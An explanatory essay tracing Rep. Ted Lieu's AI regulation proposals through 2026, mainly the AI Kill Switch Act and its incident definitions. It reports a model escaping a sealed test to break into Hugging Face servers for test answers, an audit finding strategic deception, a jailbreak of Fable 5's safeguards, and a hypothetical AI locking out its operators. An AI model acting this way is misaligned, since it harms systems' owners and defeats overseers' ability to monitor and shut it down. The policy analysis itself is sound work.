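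A year later Axios asked Lieu whether discrimination by AI hiring tools required new laws or better enforcement of old ones. He described both options, including a ban on deploying systems that fail certain checks, but did not choose between them. By spring 2025 he supported sector-specific regulation, with agencies such as the FDA writing rules for their own fields, according to Mukherjee's American Bazaar article about a podcast interview. This is Mukherjee's paraphrase, but it is consistent with the report Lieu had helped to write.

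Lieu does not seem to have explained publicly why he moved away from a single agency. The most likely reason is political. Republicans had controlled the House since the month the op-ed appeared, and a unanimous report needed the votes of Obernolte and 11 other Republicans. Lieu had already conceded in the op-ed that an agency could not pass. He may also have found Obernolte's argument about expertise persuasive, and his September 2023 remarks on sector regulators suggest that he was already partly convinced. But he does not seem to have withdrawn the original proposal.

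In June 2025 he published another newspaper article, *AI isn't just standing by. It's doing things*, in the Los Angeles Times. It was about agents, AI systems that take actions for a user, such as booking flights. He used one, OpenAI's Operator, to find the paper's submission rules and send in the article, though this time he wrote all of it himself. He warned that a rogue agent could empty someone's bank account, and cited an OpenAI audit in which the company's o3 model had engaged in strategic deception. The Task Force had not discussed general-purpose agents, he wrote, because "they weren't really a thing yet," so within six months its report had a serious gap.

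He proposed that Congress, "at a minimum," require companies that deploy large language models at scale to disclose their safety tests, the results and their security measures. He also proposed that the House turn the Task Force into a select committee, a special committee devoted to one subject, which could hold public hearings, put witnesses under oath and employ its own staff. Such a committee would have been better equipped than the commission in H.R. 4223 to get answers from AI companies, but it could not have written rules for them. The House does not appear to have created it. The disclosure requirement would not need a new agency, but somebody would have to check that the disclosures were accurate and complete.

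Lieu returned to the example of the FDA in a TEDx talk, which his office publicized in *Rep Lieu TEDx Talk* (2025). He said it was "insane" not to regulate AI as soon as possible, and recalled that the modern FDA emerged in the 1930s after medicine containing antifreeze killed more than 100 people. The example is a good argument for acting before a disaster but a weaker one for creating a new agency, because the FDA already existed when those people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. This history fits Lieu's later view, that Congress should strengthen existing regulators, at least as well as it fits the op-ed.

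### Bills on nuclear launch and federal agencies

Meanwhile Lieu worked on narrower bills that did not need a new regulator. The April 2023 Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act would deny federal money for a nuclear launch without human control, one case in which AI could destroy the world. Lieu explained his reasons in *California lawmaker Ted Lieu discusses AI regulation and legislative efforts* (2025), an account of the same podcast on his office's website. "We don't actually know how these [models] work," he said, and they can produce fluent answers that are false. He therefore wanted a person to make every launch decision.

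This is a sensible use of a statute because Congress controls the money and the government controls the weapons. Lawmakers can set a firm limit without first settling how to regulate AI companies. Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat who had worked on the Air Force's nuclear command interface, considered the bill a "no-brainer," according to Selvin. This approach would not work for most of the harms in the op-ed, which came from products and systems outside the federal government.

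Lieu's second bill, proposed in January 2024, addressed his complaint that the NIST framework was voluntary. It would require federal agencies to build the framework into their management of AI (ExecutiveGov, 2024). On 14 May 2026 he introduced a new version, H.R. 8819, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026*, with Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. Agencies would also have to work with NIST on other consistent standards and guidelines, according to FedScoop, reprinted in PubKGroup's *Federal Agencies Would Use NIST's AI Guidelines Under Bipartisan House Bill*.

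The bill would make the framework compulsory for the government's own use of AI. It would not directly bind private companies, although agencies might pass some requirements on to the firms that sell them AI. That is much less than Lieu wanted in 2023. The framework sets no minimum standard, but this matters less here because an agency can follow a process for managing risk without one.

### The American Leadership in AI Act

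On 27 April 2026 Lieu and Obernolte introduced H.R. 8516, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which turned much of the Task Force's work into legislation. It combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals, according to Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). The House referred it to seven committees.

The first of the bill's six titles covers standards and testing. It would establish in law a Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, where the Trump administration already had a center of that name. The center would evaluate AI systems and help develop voluntary best practices and technical standards. Another part of the bill supports voluntary tracking of AI vulnerabilities and incidents. The center might build the expertise that Lieu wanted from an agency in 2023, but it could not order a company to fix a model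 or keep it off the market.

The bill would add a definition of an AI system to the law on federal AI research. The definition excludes ordinary commercial products with built-in AI, such as word processing or navigation software, and presumably Lieu's toaster. Read literally, the exclusion might also cover a car with driver-assistance software, the other half of his comparison. That matters little while the center's standards are voluntary, but Congress would have to fix the exclusion before using the definition for binding rules.

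The second title would fund research and establish the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which would give researchers access to computing power. Lieu had raised the problem of limited access with Axios in 2024, when he compared AI to a branch of physics in which five companies owned every particle accelerator. He was still making this argument in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks*. More public computing would let independent researchers do safety work that companies have little commercial reason to fund, but it would not give those researchers access to a company's unreleased models.

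Some of the bill would impose legal obligations. The third title covers federal agencies' use and purchase of AI, and includes a provision on accountability when AI leads to "flawed, inaccurate, or biased decisions," according to Nextgov's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package*. The fifth would strengthen deepfake victims' right to sue, increase penalties for fraud and impersonation using AI, and protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Whistleblower protection could matter for advanced AI, since employees may be the first to learn that a company has ignored a dangerous test result. The fourth and sixth titles cover workers, small businesses and education.

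The bill's table of contents lists no section creating a regulator, a licensing system or compulsory testing of private models. It also lists no section on the disclosure of safety tests, which Lieu had called the minimum ten months earlier. The package was designed to include only measures that both parties already supported, which helps explain these omissions. The table of contents also has no section on preemption, a subject of growing dispute because the White House and some members of Congress wanted to block state AI laws.

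Even this package was still in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's page on the bill. One of its ideas had advanced separately in June, when the House science committee approved H.R. 9363, a bill to create a similar center at NIST to evaluate security risks from AI. That center would also rely on voluntary cooperation with industry, according to *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, a release from the committee's Republicans.

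## The AI Kill Switch Act of 2026

Lieu again proposed binding rules for AI companies on 23 July 2026, when he introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown after certain incidents. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would write the detailed rules, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

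Lieu's office posted a draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) dated 13 July. The introduced version has the same thresholds, reporting deadline and penalties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026).

### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that offers such a system to others through an online service or programming interface if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. TechTarget expects the revenue threshold to limit the bill mainly to major AI developers and systems builders.

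These tests are much more precise than the toaster and car examples in Lieu's 2023 op-ed, but they measure a system's size and commercial success rather than how dangerous it is. A start-up that spent $200 million on computing and had few customers would be exempt, no matter how capable its model was.

Read literally, the revenue test would also exempt a model first sold in 2026 until January 2027, because the model earned nothing in 2025. Developers replace their leading models often, so the newest and most capable ones might regularly be exempt. DHS could avoid this by treating a company's successive models as one system. The department would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after, considering a system's capabilities, national security and the burden on small businesses.

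Lieu told CNBC in August that the bill as written would not affect open (or open-weight) models, according to *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), which his office republished. He said that once a developer has released such a model, people can change whatever they want, so the government cannot work with the company to fix it. He did not rule out adding such models to an alert system later.

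### Covered incidents

Each company would need to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Lieu's office also listed throttling, which means slowing a system or limiting access to it. The draft only obliges DHS to consider requiring throttling and other partial measures, such as disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

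A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. The draft defines four kinds:

| Covered incident | What has to happen | Is harm required? |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with shutdown | Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | No |
| Serious harm | Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | Yes |
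| Concealment | The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
| Loss of control | The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | No |

The draft's examples of loss of control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission. All four kinds exclude anything that happens during red-teaming (in which testers attack a system to find its flaws) or "other structured testing."

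Lieu's office described the bill as giving the government power over a system that "can cause catastrophic harm." The draft is narrower, because DHS could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred. A test showing that a model could help someone build a biological weapon would not be enough for an order. But DHS could act before a disaster, for instance after a deployed model disabled its own monitoring, because three of the four kinds of covered incident require no harm.

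The definition of concealment is very broad and sets no minimum severity, so a company might have to report a model that hid a trivial mistake from a monitor. DHS could receive many reports of little value, and it would need staff who can identify the serious ones.

### Orders, appeals and penalties

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would carry it out, preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would check the company's compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress.

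In an August opinion article, *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Lieu summarized the approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do." The draft requires proportionality but does not oblige DHS to try a milder measure first, so it is less strict than his summary. It also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting one.

A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, and the request would fail if DHS did not answer within five days. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. A request to DHS would not suspend the order, so a company that complied could have its system offline for a week before learning the outcome. That delay is reasonable if the system is dangerous, but a mistaken order could be expensive.

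The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earned $500 million a year from its system could therefore owe a full year's revenue after defying a shutdown order for 25 days. The fines would matter much less to the largest developers. A system that earns more than $7.3 billion a year brings in over $20 million a day, so its owner could lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines for refusing. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

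One exception in the draft could undermine its main requirement. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, a company whose switch failed in an emergency could avoid a penalty by repairing it within that time. The draft does not expressly require companies to test their switches beforehand, though DHS could presumably add that in its rules.

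### The OpenAI incident at Hugging Face

Two days before Lieu introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Lieu's August article, OpenAI was giving a model a cybersecurity test in a sealed environment when the model escaped onto the internet and entered Hugging Face's servers to look for the test answers. Roll Call reported that the agent combined GPT with a model OpenAI had not yet released.

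The incident helped Lieu and Moran make their case, but it does not seem to have prompted the bill. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) pointed out that the posted draft predates Hugging Face's announcement of the intrusion by three days and OpenAI's disclosure by eight. Lieu's office nevertheless wrote that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the incident.

That is doubtful because the breach began in an internal test, and the draft excludes structured testing. Lieu could argue that the test legally ended when the model left its sealed environment, since the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment." But the draft does not define "other structured testing," and OpenAI could argue that its evaluation was still running.

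The unreleased model raises a second difficulty, because a company is covered only if it offers the system to others and has earned $500 million from it. OpenAI had not yet sold this one. GPT's involvement might bring the incident under the bill, but only if that model had earned enough in 2025 or DHS counted revenue from its predecessors.

It is also unclear whether the model lost control in the sense the bill requires. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, described loss of control as covering a risky action the developer did not intend, but the draft refers to an unintended goal. Lieu wrote that the model "was just trying to finish its homework," which suggests it was pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, by means OpenAI had not intended. The draft's examples, such as disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, could cover this, but Congress would do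 better to name unauthorized means.

Even if the bill had applied, its reporting deadline would have been too late to help stop the intrusion. DHS would have needed an earlier report from the victim or a company. In such a case, the bill would mainly make the developer preserve records and prevent a repeat. Congress could cover the breach itself by limiting the testing exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment and applying the shutdown duty to models that companies use internally.

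### The export controls on Anthropic

Lieu's other main example was the export controls that the Commerce Department placed on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls later that month.

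Lieu used this case in August to answer people who think the government already has the powers it needs. He wrote that officials had to improvise with a trade law and had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. This is his best argument for the bill, which would give companies a defined procedure and a right of appeal. But the bill might not have applied in this case. The researchers found a weakness that people could exploit, and neither that discovery nor the model's compliance with a user who exploited it clearly fits any of the bill's four kinds of incident. DHS would probably have had to wait for serious harm, and Commerce might have turned to export controls again.

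### Rulemaking without a new agency

In 2023 Lieu wanted a dedicated AI agency partly because he thought it would be nimbler than Congress. H.R. 9917 follows the same reasoning but gives the work to an existing department, DHS, which would write binding rules and revise them every year. DHS could also subpoena documents and testimony, a power that Lieu's proposed commission lacked.

The schedule looks unrealistic. DHS would have 90 days to issue its first rules, while GAO found that rulemaking takes four years on average. The draft does not waive the usual notice and comment process or provide extra money or staff. DHS would also have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, a deadline three months later than the one for the binding rules. Companies would find that guidance more useful if it came first.

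CISA specializes in cybersecurity, so it is suited to investigating a breach or inspecting a shutdown mechanism, but deciding whether a model has concealed its intentions takes a different skill. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, could help, but the draft requires DHS to consult it only before an emergency order. Lieu faced the same problem of expertise in 2023, but for a much larger group of systems.

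Lieu has also changed how he uses the FDA as an example. In the op-ed, he cited it as a precedent for a new regulator. In August 2026, he cited its power to remove contaminated food from sale, alongside toy recalls by the Consumer Product Safety Commission and car recalls by NHTSA. These comparisons support giving the government power to withdraw a dangerous product, and they do not depend on a single agency having that power over every product.

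The draft gives the power to DHS, which keeps it close to the White House. An administration could decline to use it or direct it at a company the president disliked, and the draft's main protections are judicial review and the report to Congress. In 2026, it was realistic that the administration would decline to use it. President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a "HOAX" and described himself as the only control AI needed, according to *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat* (Colvin, 2026).

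### Objections to a kill switch

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thought the discussion showed "how nontechnical various people are." He told NBC News that AI systems could not yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and he preferred mandatory monitoring, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). He may be right about what current systems can do, but a reliable switch is much easier to build before they can do more. Monitoring would not replace the switch, because someone still has to be able to act on a warning.

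The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* describes a hypothetical AI that attacks air traffic control and changes its servers' passwords to lock out its operators. A switch that depended on those passwords would then be useless. The company would need a separate way to cut the power or network connection, and even that would not stop a copy of the model running elsewhere. The draft does not set such technical requirements, so the law's value would depend heavily on CISA's rules.

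In October, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) objected in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave it unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. H.R. 9917 gives the power to order a shutdown to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but is less clear about what it would cover. Hospitals, banks or power companies might depend on the same model, and turning it off suddenly could itself cause damage. The draft requires DHS to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but does not explicitly repeat that requirement for an emergency order. The bill's broad definitions of concealment and loss of control also give the department wide discretion over when a shutdown is justified.

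The draft also leaves questions of liability open. It does not protect a company from lawsuits by customers who lose service because the company obeyed a shutdown order, and it offers no compensation if the order proves mistaken. TechTarget advised companies that buy AI to consider shutdown provisions in their contracts even before the law requires any. Congress could settle part of this with a clause protecting companies that comply in good faith.

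Lieu responded to the concern that the bill would slow innovation by telling CNBC that it would not affect how companies build their models and would apply only if a finished model turned out to have a serious flaw. He compared it to crash testing for cars. A recall is a closer comparison, since crash tests can reveal a problem before anyone buys the car.

His office also cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down. The poll is evidence of support for the switch itself, but it does not measure how many voters would trust DHS to decide when to use it.

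### The push for passage and Lieu's plans for 2027

Lieu wanted the bill passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress in January, and told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that this could be done. Democrats had just won both chambers, but Republicans would control the House until January. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that the bill was in the Homeland Security Committee, and there seems to be no record of further action by early December. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress starts, Lieu will have to reintroduce it.

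In September, senators had already blocked a similar bill from John Kennedy, who had questioned Altman at the 2023 hearing. His AI Emergency Button Act would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut their systems down.

On 18 November House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair by acclamation, making him the fourth-ranking member of their leadership. He will be the first Asian American in the post. From January he will help set the majority's agenda, a much stronger position than he had when he wrote the op-ed. He will still need Republican votes to overcome a veto, and Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won.

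Preemption will be one of the main disputes. Lieu accepts that federal law may displace state law once Congress has set what he called, in December 2025, a "reasonable standard". But according to Bloomberg Government, he would reject a bill that made federal rules a ceiling, which states could not exceed. He wants a floor, which would let states go further. California, for example, has a law calling for independent oversight of AI companies and for kill switches. A federal ceiling could override any parts of that law that went beyond the federal rules, while a floor would leave them in force. The draft of H.R. 9917 has no general preemption clause, though it would exempt the confidential information companies give DHS from state public records laws.

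This puts Lieu at odds with the original version of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It grew out of a June draft that would have preempted state rules for three years. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws offering more protection and override weaker ones. That is close to Lieu's position, but by late November Trahan had not released the bill text, and an agreement with Obernolte would depend on the exact wording.

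Lieu is also drafting "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill" with a federal floor. It could fill the largest gap in the Kill Switch Act, which mostly applies after a company has released a system and something has gone wrong. Testing before release might have caught the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Testing alone would not have prevented the breach at Hugging Face, which happened during a test, so the bill would also need rules on how companies contain the models they are testing.

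There is no sign so far that Lieu's bill would create a dedicated AI agency. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont does support the idea. In September 2026 he unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).
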